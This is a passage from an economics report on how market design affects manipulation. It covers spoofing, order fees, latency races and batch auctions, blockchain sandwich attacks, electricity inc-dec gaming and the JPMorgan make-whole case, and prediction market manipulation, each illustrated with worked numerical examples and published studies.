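Whether ordinary traders benefited overall depended on how sharply the asset's value changed. With small or moderate changes, they did better when the exchange hid one or two levels than when it showed everything. With large changes, hiding even one level made them worse off, because a hidden order could be out of date by the time it came into view.

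A more sophisticated spoofer can try to uncover the hidden prices. Suppose the exchange hides one price level, so that the best bid of 100 is hidden and the highest visible bid is 95. The spoofer bids 101, which becomes the hidden bid and makes the bid of 100 visible. The spoofer then cancels the bid of 101 and places the false order at 99 instead of 94. The risk is that a seller accepts the bid of 101 before the spoofer can cancel it.

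Wang and colleagues conclude that the effort and risk of probing exceed the gains, but in all ten of the equilibria they tested, some version of probing earned the exploiter significantly more than ordinary spoofing. It took several attempts each time, between 5 and 19 when the probes began one price step above the visible bid. The researchers argue that so many cancelled orders would make the spoofer easier to detect, but the simulation does not include a penalty for detection. More aggressive probing, which tried to expose several hidden levels, failed in the simulation because other traders accepted the spoofer's orders. Cloaking may therefore need support from surveillance or a charge on orders, particularly against programs that can easily send many orders.

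### Charging for orders that do not trade

Several exchanges have introduced such charges, usually for firms whose orders greatly outnumber their trades. The Milan exchange introduced its charge on 2 April 2012, reportedly at the request of CONSOB, Italy's market regulator. CONSOB's head told a Senate committee that sudden cancellations could give a misleading picture of the order book and make manipulation easier.

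*Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) describes the scheme and its effects. Each day the exchange divided a firm's orders by its trades. If the ratio was above 100, the firm paid one euro cent for each extra order. The rate rose to 2.5 cents at the highest ratios, and a firm paid at most €1,000 a day. A firm that placed 30,000 orders and made 100 trades in a day would have paid €200.

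These are small sums for a trading firm, but firms responded strongly. CONSOB's researchers found that the average ratio fell from between 30 and 200 orders per trade to 10 or fewer, and that the exchange collected almost nothing. Only seven firms had averaged more than 100 orders per trade before the change. Friederich and Payne suspect these firms feared stricter rules if they did not comply.

To measure the effect on other traders, the study compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar shares from other eurozone countries over the two months before and after the fee began.

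| Measure | Change in Italian shares relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Spread | No significant change |
| Orders waiting at the best prices | Down about 20% |
| Orders waiting at the five best prices | Down about 30% |
| Price impact over ten trades | Up about 45% |
| Value of shares traded | Down about 10% |

Some of the missing orders may have been false, but Friederich and Payne conclude that much of the lost supply was genuine. Orders also disappeared at the best prices, where a spoofer runs the greatest risk of trading, and real trades moved prices further than before. The number of orders waiting at the best prices also fell across all venues combined, so the lost supply had not simply moved to rival venues.

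The likely reason is that the fee fell mainly on market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. Market makers placed more than 80% of all high-frequency orders on the Nordic exchanges, according to research that Friederich and Payne cite. A firm that gets closer to a fee with each revision has a reason to offer fewer shares, especially at prices where it seldom trades.

Higher price impact also makes it easier to manipulate a benchmark with real trades, so a fee meant to discourage spoofing could encourage another kind of manipulation. In the earlier example, where purchases counted for a fifth of the settlement price, manipulation would become profitable if price impact rose by 50%, and a rise of 45% is close to that.

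The US trading venue DirectEdge dropped a similar scheme in 2012 after three months. It told the US securities regulator that the charge, which was meant to attract liquidity, appeared to have reduced it and may have discouraged traders from posting orders at several prices in less active securities.

Oslo designed its fee more carefully. From September 2012 it charged firms that placed more than 70 orders per trade, but it counted mainly orders that traders cancelled or changed within one second, according to Flanagan (2012) in *Exchange Fee Structure May Save HFT From Regulatory Claws*. The Trade's *Norwegian bourse seeks to limit order cancellations* reported that the exchange exempted orders that stayed in the book for some time, and changes that narrowed the spread or increased the number of shares on offer.

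Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2014), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that traders quickly changed their behaviour to avoid the fee. In a 2016 version, they add that the average order became larger. The number of orders per trade fell, while spreads, volatility and the supply of waiting orders were largely unchanged. They contrast this with Italy and Canada, where liquidity worsened after similar measures, and think the difference is probably because Oslo's rules encouraged firms to keep supplying orders.

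Neither the Italian nor the Norwegian study measured manipulation, so a fall in orders per trade is not evidence that spoofing fell. These fees depend on how many orders a firm places, whatever their size, and a spoofer can create a false impression with one large order. Oslo's exemptions may even have protected spoofers along with market makers, because a false order that stays in the book for more than a second also adds to the shares on display.

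## Changing when orders are processed and in what sequence

Most exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so when news changes what a share is worth, market makers have to race to withdraw their old offers.

Suppose a share is worth $10.00 and a firm offers to sell 1,000 shares at $10.01. A related futures contract jumps, and every trading firm can see that the share is now worth $10.05. The firm sends a cancellation while four rivals send orders to buy at $10.01. If a rival's order arrives before the cancellation, the rival gains 4 cents a share, or $40, and the firm loses the same amount. If all five are equally fast, each message is equally likely to arrive first, so the firm loses four times out of five.

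Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. It is usually legal, and it is not strictly manipulation, because the sniper misleads nobody and pushes the price towards its correct level. It belongs in this report because the exchange's rule creates the profit. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 that processing orders one at a time rewards the firm whose order arrives first, even when all the firms learn the same public news at the same moment. Persuading one firm not to snipe would leave the $40 for another.

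Ordinary investors pay for the races, because market makers widen their spreads to cover what they lose to snipers. Firms also spend heavily on microwave links, undersea cables and buildings next to exchanges. If all five firms in the example buy a faster connection, each still has a one-in-five chance of coming first.

### How a batch auction removes the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would hold a call auction at the end of every short interval, such as a tenth of a second, throughout the day. Orders that arrive in the same interval would count as simultaneous.

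In the example, the firm now has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it does, the old offer never enters the auction and the rivals have nothing to buy at $10.01.

Suppose instead that the firm fails to notice the news. Its 1,000 shares are still on offer at $10.01, and each of the four rivals wants all of them. Arriving first no longer helps, so the rivals have to compete on price. A bid of $10.02 loses to a bid of $10.03, and so on up to $10.05. If two rivals bid $10.05, that becomes the auction price, because at any lower price buyers would want more shares than the firm is selling. The firm then receives what its shares are worth, and the rivals gain nothing.

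A small speed advantage still matters at the end of an interval. If snipers react a ten-thousandth of a second sooner than the firm, they can beat its cancellation only when the news arrives just before the auction. With an interval of a tenth of a second, that happens for about one piece of news in a thousand.

### What the races cost

Ordinary market data show who traded but not who tried and failed, so they don't show who lost a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2022) used message data, which also record failed attempts to trade or cancel. Their data contained about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. They counted a race whenever at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and at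 least one failed.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. These races accounted for 22% of trading volume in those shares. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly later than a loser's because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

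The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth showed a loss a second later. But the profits went to few firms, and six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that race profits were about 0.5 basis points of the value of all other trading. The effective spread, which measures what traders pay to deal immediately, averaged just over 3 basis points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives their estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

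The estimated total is about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure is rough because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange. The 17% is also calculated for a hypothetical market without races, and London did not change its rules to test it.

Ending the races might not protect a benchmark. Races accounted for 31% of all price impact in the London data, so batching might reduce price impact as well as the spread. If both fell in the same proportion, so would the two sides of the profit condition, wLQ and s. A manipulation that was profitable before would still be profitable, though it would earn less.

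### Delaying only some orders

A speed bump is a smaller change. The exchange still processes messages one at a time, but holds some of them back for a fraction of a second. Delaying every message equally would not change who wins a race. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, but this mainly helps orders whose prices the exchange updates without delay.

An asymmetric speed bump delays orders that would trade at once but lets cancellations through immediately. The firm in the example could then withdraw its offer before its rivals' orders took effect. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) accept in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that this can also solve the problem of latency arbitrage.

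The drawback of delaying orders is that market makers can also avoid trading with honest investors. Suppose an investor buys shares on several exchanges at once. A market maker on the exchange with the delay can see the purchases elsewhere and cancel its offer while the investor's order is still waiting.

Canada's TSX Alpha exchange introduced a speed bump of this kind in 2015, with a random delay of one to three milliseconds. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that trading costs rose across the Canadian market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), by Bank of Canada researchers, found no effect on market-wide costs. The exchange also changed its fees when it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's effect harder to isolate.

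### Why batches can raise costs

Batching removes the advantage of speed, but not the advantage of knowing something others don't. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) show in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* that batching can even make it more expensive to trade with better-informed people.

In their example, a seller has two shares, and either one or two buyers will arrive, with equal probability. Because buyers may know something about the shares' value, the number who arrive is informative. The shares are worth $1 each if one buyer comes and $2 each if two do. If the seller asks $1 for the first share and $2 for the second, the auction price is $1 with one buyer and $2 with two, and the seller breaks even.

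The seller can do better by asking $1.50 for the first share, which earns 50 cents when only one buyer comes. Competition would normally remove this markup, but here undercutting the seller loses money on average. If a rival offers a share at $1.40, it gains 40 cents when one buyer comes. When two buyers come, the two cheapest offers set a price of $1.50 for shares worth $2, so the rival loses 50 cents.

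In the full model, batches cost investors more than continuous trading when informed trading is common relative to public news and many trades arrive in each interval. Otherwise batches cost less. As a remedy, Eibelshäuser and Smetak propose letting traders make their orders conditional on how far demand exceeds supply in the auction, which removes the markup entirely in their model.

The length of the interval between auctions also matters. In *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2020) point out that when auctions are very frequent, a fast trader is more likely to be alone in one, with no rival to bid up the price of an outdated offer. Haas and Zoican (2016) are more pessimistic in an earlier model, *Discrete or continuous trading?*, where they find that batching can make trading more expensive unless auctions are particularly frequent or infrequent.

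### Taiwan's move away from batches

The best evidence comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which gave up batch auctions. It had long run auctions throughout the day, and between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between them from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the shorter intervals improved the market overall. On 23 March 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading, which it expected to be more efficient and to give traders more information before they traded (Taipei Times, 2020). The switch came during the pandemic sell-off, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable.

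Two studies adjust for the pandemic in different ways and have conflicting findings about what happened to trading costs: *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2021), by Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, and *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), by Citadel Securities, a large market-making firm.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100 large Taiwanese shares with 100 similar Korean ones | Taiwan with Hong Kong |
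| Period | November 2019 to January 2020, and May to July 2020 | A year before and a year after |
| Trading volume | Up | Up 15% |
| Spread | Effective spread up 5.1% | Down, using price volatility as a proxy |
| Waiting orders | Down 3.4% at the best prices, with weak statistical support | More than doubled over five price levels |

Indriawan and colleagues also split the spread into two parts. The part covering market makers' losses to faster or better-informed traders rose by 36%, as the theory of latency races predicts. The part covering their other costs and profits fell by 11%, perhaps because market makers could manage their holdings more cheaply when they could trade at any moment. In the least-traded shares the two changes cancelled out, so continuous trading raised costs mainly in busy shares. It had a mixed effect on how accurately prices reflected information.

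Eibelshäuser and Smetak's estimate of trading costs is more convincing than that of Citadel Securities. They compare similar shares and leave out the months of the crash, but get much the same result with those months included. They also cite a study of the switch by Riccò and Wang that found lower spreads under batches. Citadel Securities has a commercial interest in continuous trading, and it infers spreads from two-minute price movements. Even its highest estimate of investors' savings, 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year, is only about 0.2 basis points of the value traded.

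Citadel Securities' finding of a deeper supply of orders is harder to dismiss, because most of that depth was beyond the best prices, which Indriawan and colleagues did not examine. A large investor might benefit from it even if small trades became more expensive. Taiwan's five-second interval was also much longer than needed to stop a latency race, so its results are only a rough guide to auctions that last a fraction of a second.

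### How to profit from choosing the sequence

Traders on a stock exchange compete to be first. On many blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, users' transactions instead wait in a public queue until a block producer gathers a batch of them, called a block, and decides the order in which they take effect.

This power is valuable on a decentralised exchange, where people trade with a program instead of with each other. The program holds a pool of two currencies and sets the price from the amounts in the pool. Under a common formula, the product of the two amounts must stay the same after every trade.

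Suppose a pool contains 1,000 tokens and $100,000 in digital dollars, so a token costs about $100. A user wants to spend $10,000 on tokens. If no other trade came first, the pool would then hold $110,000 and 909.1 tokens, which keeps the product of the two balances unchanged. The user would receive 90.9 tokens, at an average price of $110.

A block producer who sees this order waiting can place trades on both sides of it, which is known as a sandwich attack:

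1. The attacker spends $5,000 and receives 47.6 tokens, which raises the price.
2. The user's $10,000 now buys only 82.8 tokens, at an average of about $121, and raises the price further.
3. The attacker sells the 47.6 tokens for $5,971.

Before fees, the attacker makes $971 and the user receives 8.1 fewer tokens. If the attacker bought and sold back without the user's trade in between, the formula would return exactly $5,000. All the profit therefore comes from making the user trade at a distorted price, which, unlike sniping, is manipulation in the strict sense.

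Other traders can attempt the same attack by paying the block producer for the right positions in the block. Inverso and colleagues observe that this makes the mechanism that orders transactions part of the incentive problem.

Users can limit their losses by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept. If the user above insists on at least 90, an attacker can make at most about $110. But a strict minimum makes the trade more likely to fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons.

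### Taking away the power to choose

Batch clearing works on a blockchain as it does on a stock exchange. If every trade in a block takes place at one price, the sequence within the block no longer matters. An attacker who buys and sells the same tokens within the block gets the same price both times and gains nothing. The block producer can still leave out some orders, or buy in one block and sell in a later one.

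Another approach is to hide transactions until it is too late to exploit them. Users of Ethereum, a large blockchain, can send transactions to a private queue that only certain block builders can see. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) studies the main drawback, less certain execution. If builders with access to the private queue produce 60% of blocks, a private transaction has a 40% chance of missing the next block. In the model, traders return to the public queue when more builders lack access. Users of a private queue must also trust the builders who can see it.

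A third approach leaves transactions visible and restricts the order in which the block producer can execute them. *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules* (Ferreira and Parkes, 2022) proposes an ordering rule and a fast algorithm that anyone can use to check whether the block producer followed it. Roughly, if the trades so far have raised the price above its level at the start of the block, the next trade must be a sale, and if they have lowered it, the next trade must be a purchase, as long as trades of the required type remain.

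This blocks the sandwich above. The attacker's purchase raises the price above $100, so the attacker's sale has to come next. That sale returns the price to $100, and the user then receives the full 90.9 tokens. If the user's purchase goes first, the user also gets the original price.

Ferreira and Parkes prove that for any sequencing rule without randomness, there is some set of user transactions from which the block producer can make a risk-free profit. Their own rule guarantees only that each user either gets a price at least as good as if theirs were the only transaction in the block, or gets a worse price from which the block producer gains nothing. They leave open whether a rule with some randomness could do better.

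The guarantee applies to pools of two tokens. The rule considers each block separately, so an attacker could move the attack across blocks by buying in one, letting the user's purchase go first in the next, and then selling. The rule allows this order because the price is above its starting level after the user's purchase, and the attacker still makes $971. But the attack is riskier than before because someone else may sell at the inflated price between the attacker's purchase and the user's.

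### Who would adopt these rules

The operators who would have to introduce these rules often profit from the existing ones. Budish and colleagues estimate that US stock exchanges earn an average of only $0.0001 per share from each side of a trade. In 2015 the three main exchange companies earned $675 million to $790 million from fast data feeds and from renting space for traders' computers beside their own, and Budish and colleagues put the 2022 figure at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion. Much of what traders pay for would lose its value if being a microsecond faster no longer gave them an advantage.

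They use a model to explain why competition may not solve this. US rules make it easy to trade the same share on any exchange, so one exchange that adopted batch auctions would attract traders and could charge them for the savings. But if other exchanges copied it, competition would drive trading fees down again, and none of the exchanges would have income from speed.

Suppose two exchanges each earn $10 million a year from selling speed. One could earn $15 million by processing orders in batches instead, but if the other copies it a year later, both earn nothing after that. An exchange that expects to be in business for more than a year and a half therefore earns more by keeping its current rules.

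The same model suggests that regulators need only make switching profitable for the first exchange, for example by protecting it from imitation for a limited time, rather than force every exchange to change. Budish and colleagues calculate that the necessary incentive could be small compared with the sums at stake.

Their explanation fits what exchanges have done. Batch auctions accounted for only about 1.5% of European share trading in January 2019, according to figures that Eibelshäuser and Smetak cite. In the United States, Cboe won approval in 2021 to run them on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading alongside them. Exchanges may also favor continuous trading because it brings in more revenue. In Taiwan, trading volume rose after the switch to continuous trading, and Indriawan and colleagues note that exchanges' revenue depends on volume.

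Self-interest may not fully explain why batch auctions are not more widely used, since they also have drawbacks. Jagannathan finds that holding auctions a minute apart would make stock-price crashes significantly less severe, but calls for market experiments to find out why the design has not spread and what academic research may be missing.

Even an operator that adopts a good rule may not follow it. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li, in *Credible Auctions* (2020), call a rule credible if the operator cannot gain by breaking it in a way that no participant would detect. The sealed second-price auction is not credible, because the seller can invent a bid just below the highest one. They show that, under standard assumptions about bidders, an auction that maximises the seller's revenue cannot combine three properties: bidders each submit one sealed bid, honesty is always best, and the seller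 is credible. A sealed auction where winners pay their own bids lacks the second property, and an auction with a rising price lacks the first.

A batch auction on a stock exchange has a similar weakness. Each trader sees the final price but not the orders behind it, so a dishonest operator could add a false order to move the price. Outside auditors can reduce this risk, but traders then have to rely on the auditors.

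On a public blockchain, anyone can use the order of transactions in a published block to prove that its producer broke Ferreira and Parkes's rule. This makes the rule easier to trust, but does not make block producers want it, since they would give up income from sandwich attacks. An exchange that wants to attract users has more reason to insist on the rule than block producers do. The check covers only the transactions in the block. A producer who leaves one out can say that it arrived too late, which is much harder to disprove.

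## Linked markets and goals outside the market

A market operator's rule covers only its own market, even if the rule is good and the operator follows it faithfully. Participants may also have stakes in another market. Electricity is the clearest example because companies trade the same power at several stages, each with its own price.

In Europe, most electricity is traded in a day-ahead auction, which sets prices for the following day. Most countries have a single national price, and the auction ignores the limits of the power lines inside the country, as Holmberg explains in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it* (2024). The result may therefore require a line to carry more power than it can. The system operator, which runs the grid, corrects this through redispatch, paying plants beyond the bottleneck to produce more and having plants behind it produce less. In some countries, including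 Britain, Italy and Sweden, a market sets the prices for these changes. A plant that cuts its output has already sold the power, so it buys the power back from the operator and will pay up to what it saves on fuel.

### Selling power and buying it back

Suppose all of a country's electricity customers are in the south, and they need 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a particular hour. The line from the north can carry only 500 MWh.

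| Plants | Available output | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Northern wind | 400 MWh | €0 |
| Northern coal | 200 MWh | €40 |
| Northern gas | 300 MWh | €80 |
| Southern gas | 1,000 MWh | €60 |

If every plant offers its power at cost, the auction accepts all the wind and coal power and 400 MWh from the south, at €60 per MWh. The north has then sold 600 MWh, 100 MWh more than the line can carry. The coal plants buy back 100 MWh at €40, and the operator buys 100 MWh in the south at €60. The correction costs the operator €2,000.

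The northern gas plant is too expensive to run at a price of €60. But if its owner expects the line to be congested, the plant can make money without running:

1. The owner offers 300 MWh in the day-ahead auction at €0. The auction accepts the offer and pays €60, because southern plants still set the price.
2. The north has now sold 900 MWh, so the operator needs northern plants to buy back 400 MWh.
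3. The gas plant would pay up to €80 to avoid running, but the operator also needs 100 MWh from the coal plants, which will pay only €40. The buy-back price is therefore €40 for everyone.
4. The gas plant buys back all 300 MWh at €40 and keeps the difference of €20 per MWh, or €6,000 in total.

Every plant produces the same amount as before, but the correction now costs €8,000 instead of €2,000, and customers pay the difference. Traders call this the "inc-dec game", short for increase and decrease. The gas plant's owner has not moved either price, so this isn't manipulation in the strict sense, although the owner sold power that the plant was never going to produce.

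### Why competition does not stop it

The gas plant in the example takes both prices as given, so breaking up large power companies would not help. Hirth and Schlecht (2020) show in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets* that the game is possible under perfect competition. They argue that it comes from combining a first stage with one price everywhere and a second stage with local prices. Anyone who can predict the difference can trade on it. The profits also encourage investors to build plants where the grid can't use them.

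Later work generalizes this result. Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets*, find that playing the game remains rational when plants don't know their rivals' costs or the exact state of the grid. None of the seven variations of their model that they tried removed the game entirely. Linnenbrink (2026), in *The Cost of Fairness in Electricity Markets*, considers any two-stage market in which all producers can get a uniform price in the first stage and may refuse to take part in the second. Such a market always costs more than a well-designed single-stage market if its final schedule favours some producers over others.

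The most direct remedy is to use local prices from the start, which economists call nodal pricing. In the example, power would cost €40 in the north and €60 in the south. The northern gas plant could only sell and buy back at the same €40 price. The operator would earn €20 on each of the 500 MWh that cross the line. If it passed this €10,000 on to customers, they would pay €50,000 in total, compared with €68,000 when the gas plant games the market.

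When California opened its electricity market to competition in the late 1990s, it used two large price zones and paid plants market prices to relieve congestion inside them. Companies including Enron exploited the difference between the zonal prices and these payments. According to *Study*, a Hertie School news item on Hirth and Schlecht's work, regulators recognised the flaw as early as 1999, and the gaming contributed to the state's energy crisis of 2000–01. California switched to nodal pricing in 2009. All deregulated US electricity markets now use it, and Holmberg reports that the inc-dec game has become less of a problem there.

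European governments have resisted nodal pricing, partly because many politicians think it is unfair for people in the same country to pay different prices. Nodal pricing would also leave some market participants worse off, such as the northern wind farms in the example, which would earn €20 less per MWh.

Germany instead pays plants according to their costs when it changes their output. *Zonal vs. Nodal Pricing* (2024) explains that this makes a plant indifferent to the change. In the example, the northern gas plant would have to hand back the €80 per MWh it saved on fuel, and would lose €20. This works only if the operator knows each plant's costs. Cost-based payment also doesn't relieve the congestion itself. Linnenbrink notes that redispatch costs in the German-Luxembourg zone rose from €1.3 billion in 2019 to €2.8 billion in 2024. But Holmberg cites an estimate that Germany would need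 four to eight times as much redispatch if it paid market prices.

Holmberg also suggests network charges as a partial substitute for local prices. If northern plants paid €20 for each MWh they produced, a coal plant would save €60 by not running. The buy-back price would then rise to €60, leaving the gas plant nothing to gain. The right charge is difficult to set because it changes from hour to hour with congestion.

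The game's cost in practice is less certain. Britain's energy regulator estimated that inc-dec gaming at the congested border between Scotland and England added £19–36 million to redispatch costs, while gaming that relied on market power added £106–115 million. Zobernig argues that uncertainty and rivals' responses considerably reduce the long-run gains. The example supports part of this argument. If northern gas plants with another 200 MWh joined in, the north alone could meet all the demand in the auction, so the auction price would fall to €40 and the gap would disappear. But plants that cannot coordinate may still play the game on many days before that happens.

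### JPMorgan and the make-whole payments

Nodal pricing removed one gap between stages in California, but others remained. A plant may have to start up and run for hours when the market price doesn't cover its costs. California's grid operator, CAISO, tops up the earnings of plants it tells to run so that they recover at least the price they bid. Without these "make-whole" payments, owners might refuse to offer plants the grid needs.

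From 2010, the US bank JPMorgan used this rule to profit from old gas-fired plants in Southern California that were usually too expensive to compete. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) sets out the facts, which the bank's energy subsidiary admitted. CAISO let plants bid up to twice the estimated cost of running at their lowest possible output. At one plant, this minimum was 91 MWh and cost about $45 per MWh. JPMorgan bid $90 per MWh when market prices averaged $30 to $35.

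CAISO would rarely have chosen the plant at that price. But JPMorgan also offered the power above the minimum at −$30, meaning it would pay CAISO to take that power. If the plant offered another 130 MWh at −$30, the average price of the whole offer would be about $19, and CAISO's software would rate the offer as cheap.

The plant then bought back the extra power in the real-time market and ran at its minimum. This set one factor in the payment formula to zero, so CAISO paid the full $90 on top of the plant's market revenue instead of just making up the difference. On 22 September 2010, one plant lost $34,605 at market prices but received $159,987 in make-whole payments. In October, staff projected profits of $1.5–2.0 billion by the end of 2018 if the strategy worked at all the bank's Californian plants.

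In March 2011 CAISO asked FERC to approve a rule change that would block these bids, and FERC approved it. JPMorgan then found other ways to make CAISO pay its bid price. The table shows some of them.

| Period | JPMorgan's bids | Why CAISO paid |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | $1 for helping to balance the grid, then $999 for energy | The plants had to raise their output to provide the service they had sold |
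| April to June 2011 | −$30 late in the evening, then $999 from midnight to 2 am | The plants could not reduce their output instantly at midnight |
| March to November 2012 | −$30 for three hours before midnight, then high prices the next day | The plants had to run for at least 24 hours once they started |
| March to November 2012 | Under $50, then $1,000 after CAISO gave notice that it needed the plant | CAISO paid the bid price for special orders |

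FERC's staff counted 12 strategies in all, including some in the Midwest. JPMorgan began ten of them while the investigation was under way.

### What the rules and the penalty achieved

The rule changes worked quickly. The Californian and Midwestern operators made four emergency requests for changes that would take effect the day each was filed, and California made a fifth request on a faster timetable than usual. FERC approved all five, and the payments stopped without anyone having to prove what JPMorgan intended.

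An existing rule worked even better. On one day in February 2011, JPMorgan alternated low and high bids from hour to hour in the Midwest so that its plants would earn high prices while they raised and lowered their output. The operator's software withheld make-whole payments while the plants were changing output, and the bank lost $139,000 that day.

But each change blocked only one way of manipulating the market. The midnight bids of 2011 and the longer-running ones of 2012 both exploited the fact that the auction committed plants one day at a time, although their physical limits carried over into the next. Most of the Californian strategies also depended on CAISO paying what the firm had bid rather than what it cost to run the plant. Repaying only verified costs would have removed most of the profit from all of these strategies at once, but CAISO would have needed much better information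 about costs.

Enforcement was slower than redesigning the market, but broader. In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, a $285 million penalty plus $125 million in alleged profits, without admitting or denying that it had broken the rules. FERC's ban on manipulation covers conduct that no specific market rule forbids, and FERC argued that no list of banned tactics could be complete. The settlement also returned money to the people who had overpaid, including $124 million to customers in California.

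The threat of a penalty probably didn't deter much. The settlement came almost three years after the first bids, and the bank kept trying new ones during the investigation. The total payment was about 3.3 times the alleged profits. A trader who expected to pay that much if caught would still gain on average as long as the chance of being caught was below about 30%.

CAISO corrected a separate flaw in the same payment formula and also recalculated past payments, which it expected to recover $52 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013). Traders have less incentive to exploit a loophole before the operator notices it if they may later lose the gains.

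### Losing on one contract to gain on another

Nodal pricing also creates a new outside stake. Because prices differ by location, companies buy transmission rights, contracts that pay the difference between the day-ahead prices at two places. These protect a company that produces power in one place and sells it in another, but they also reward any holder who can widen the difference.

Traders can do this with virtual bids, which let them buy power in the day-ahead market and sell it back in the real-time market without handling any. Birge, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2017), in *Limits to Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*, give an example with a line that can carry 100 MWh from A to B. Power costs $10 per MWh at A. Customers at B buy 100 MWh if the price is $20, and 1 MWh less for each dollar above that. A trader has paid $10 per MWh for transmission rights on 100 MWh. The price difference between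 A and B is also $10, so the trader breaks even.

Now the trader makes a virtual purchase of 10 MWh at B. The line is already full, so the price at B has to rise to $30 before other customers give up 10 MWh. The trader sells the 10 MWh back at a real-time price of $8 and loses $220. But the transmission rights now pay $20 each, a gain of $1,000 after their cost. The trader makes $780 overall, although the virtual purchase looks like a mistake to anyone who sees only that market.

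Birge and colleagues looked for this pattern in the electricity market of the American Midwest. Day-ahead prices there were usually higher than real-time prices, so virtual buyers lost money on average. Some kept buying for more than a year despite steady losses. Places with more transmission rights had more virtual buying relative to selling, and virtual buyers lost more where the rights were more profitable.

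The data did not show which bidders held transmission rights, so the evidence is indirect. Some of the losses had innocent explanations. The bidder that lost the most, $15 million, was probably a company protecting itself against high real-time prices. But the pattern matches a case that FERC brought against the trading firm Louis Dreyfus, which settled for $7 million. The trader responsible had written a graduate thesis on the technique. Ledgerwood (2012), in *Using Virtual Bids to Manipulate the Value of Financial Transmission Rights*, finds similar reasoning in a $245 million settlement with the energy company Constellation.

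Between November 2008 and April 2011, the Midwestern operator's charges on virtual sales were as high as the typical gap between day-ahead and real-time prices. The link between virtual buying and transmission rights appeared in that period and disappeared after the charges fell. In the example, an honest trader could sell at B for $30, buy back at $8, and push the price down again, but a high charge on virtual sales keeps that trader away. In the profit condition, a fee normally reduces the manipulator's profit, but this one fell on the traders who would have corrected the price.

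### When manipulation moves elsewhere

Manipulation that moves elsewhere can undo a reform without leaving any trace in the market that the operator changed. In Athens, some of the manipulation moved from the closing auction to the price set just before it. JPMorgan shifted its strategy between hours of the day and types of payment, and a trader with transmission rights profits from a different contract.

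A reform can still be worthwhile if the next best opportunity to manipulate is smaller or riskier than the one it closes. To check this, researchers have to add up the gains across all the linked markets, which requires data on who holds which positions. Birge and colleagues could not match bidders to their contracts, and most exchanges know even less about positions on other venues.

Displacement is less likely when a reform removes the source of the profit. Nodal pricing removes the predictable gap between the price at which a northern plant sells its power and the price at which it buys it back, so no pattern of bids can exploit it. If a rule only bans one pattern of bids, the gap remains and the owner can exploit it with another.

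### Manipulators who do not want money

Some people trade to change a price rather than to profit from the trade. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a candidate wins an election. If the contract costs 40 cents, observers take this to mean that the candidate has a 40% chance of winning. Politicians have bet on themselves to raise this price and look more popular. Even if they lose money on the bet, they may consider it an inexpensive form of advertising.

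*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. Suppose that research costing $500 would show that a candidate's true chance is 40%. If the price is 50 cents and other traders will buy only 2,000 contracts, someone who does the research and sells to them can expect to make $200, less than the research costs. If a manipulator is willing to buy another 8,000 at that price, the expected gain rises to $1,000. More traders then do the research, and their selling moves the price towards 40 cents.

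In Hanson and Oprea's model, the other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants. They correct for the manipulation they expect on average, so that part doesn't affect the price. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can improve accuracy on average, because it raises the reward for being informed. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* stresses that this applies when other traders expect manipulation and respond to it. If their behaviour stays the same, a manipulator who buys more still raises the price.

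The argument holds only if there are informed traders with enough money to bet against the manipulator. *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2010) found that determined, well-funded manipulators in laboratory markets could destroy the information in prices and mislead forecasters. But the unfilled bids and offers remained informative, so an operator might do better to publish those than the price of the last trade.

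### How long a distortion lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, where people bet with a currency they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They placed bets that raised the estimated probability by 5 percentage points in one group and lowered it by 5 points in another, and they left the third alone. The table shows the gap between the first two groups.

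| Time after the bet | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| One week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Other traders corrected a quarter of the distortion in the first week but little more in the next three. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to traders learning from prices. Someone who sees 55% instead of 50% may conclude that other people know something they don't, and become less willing to bet against that price.

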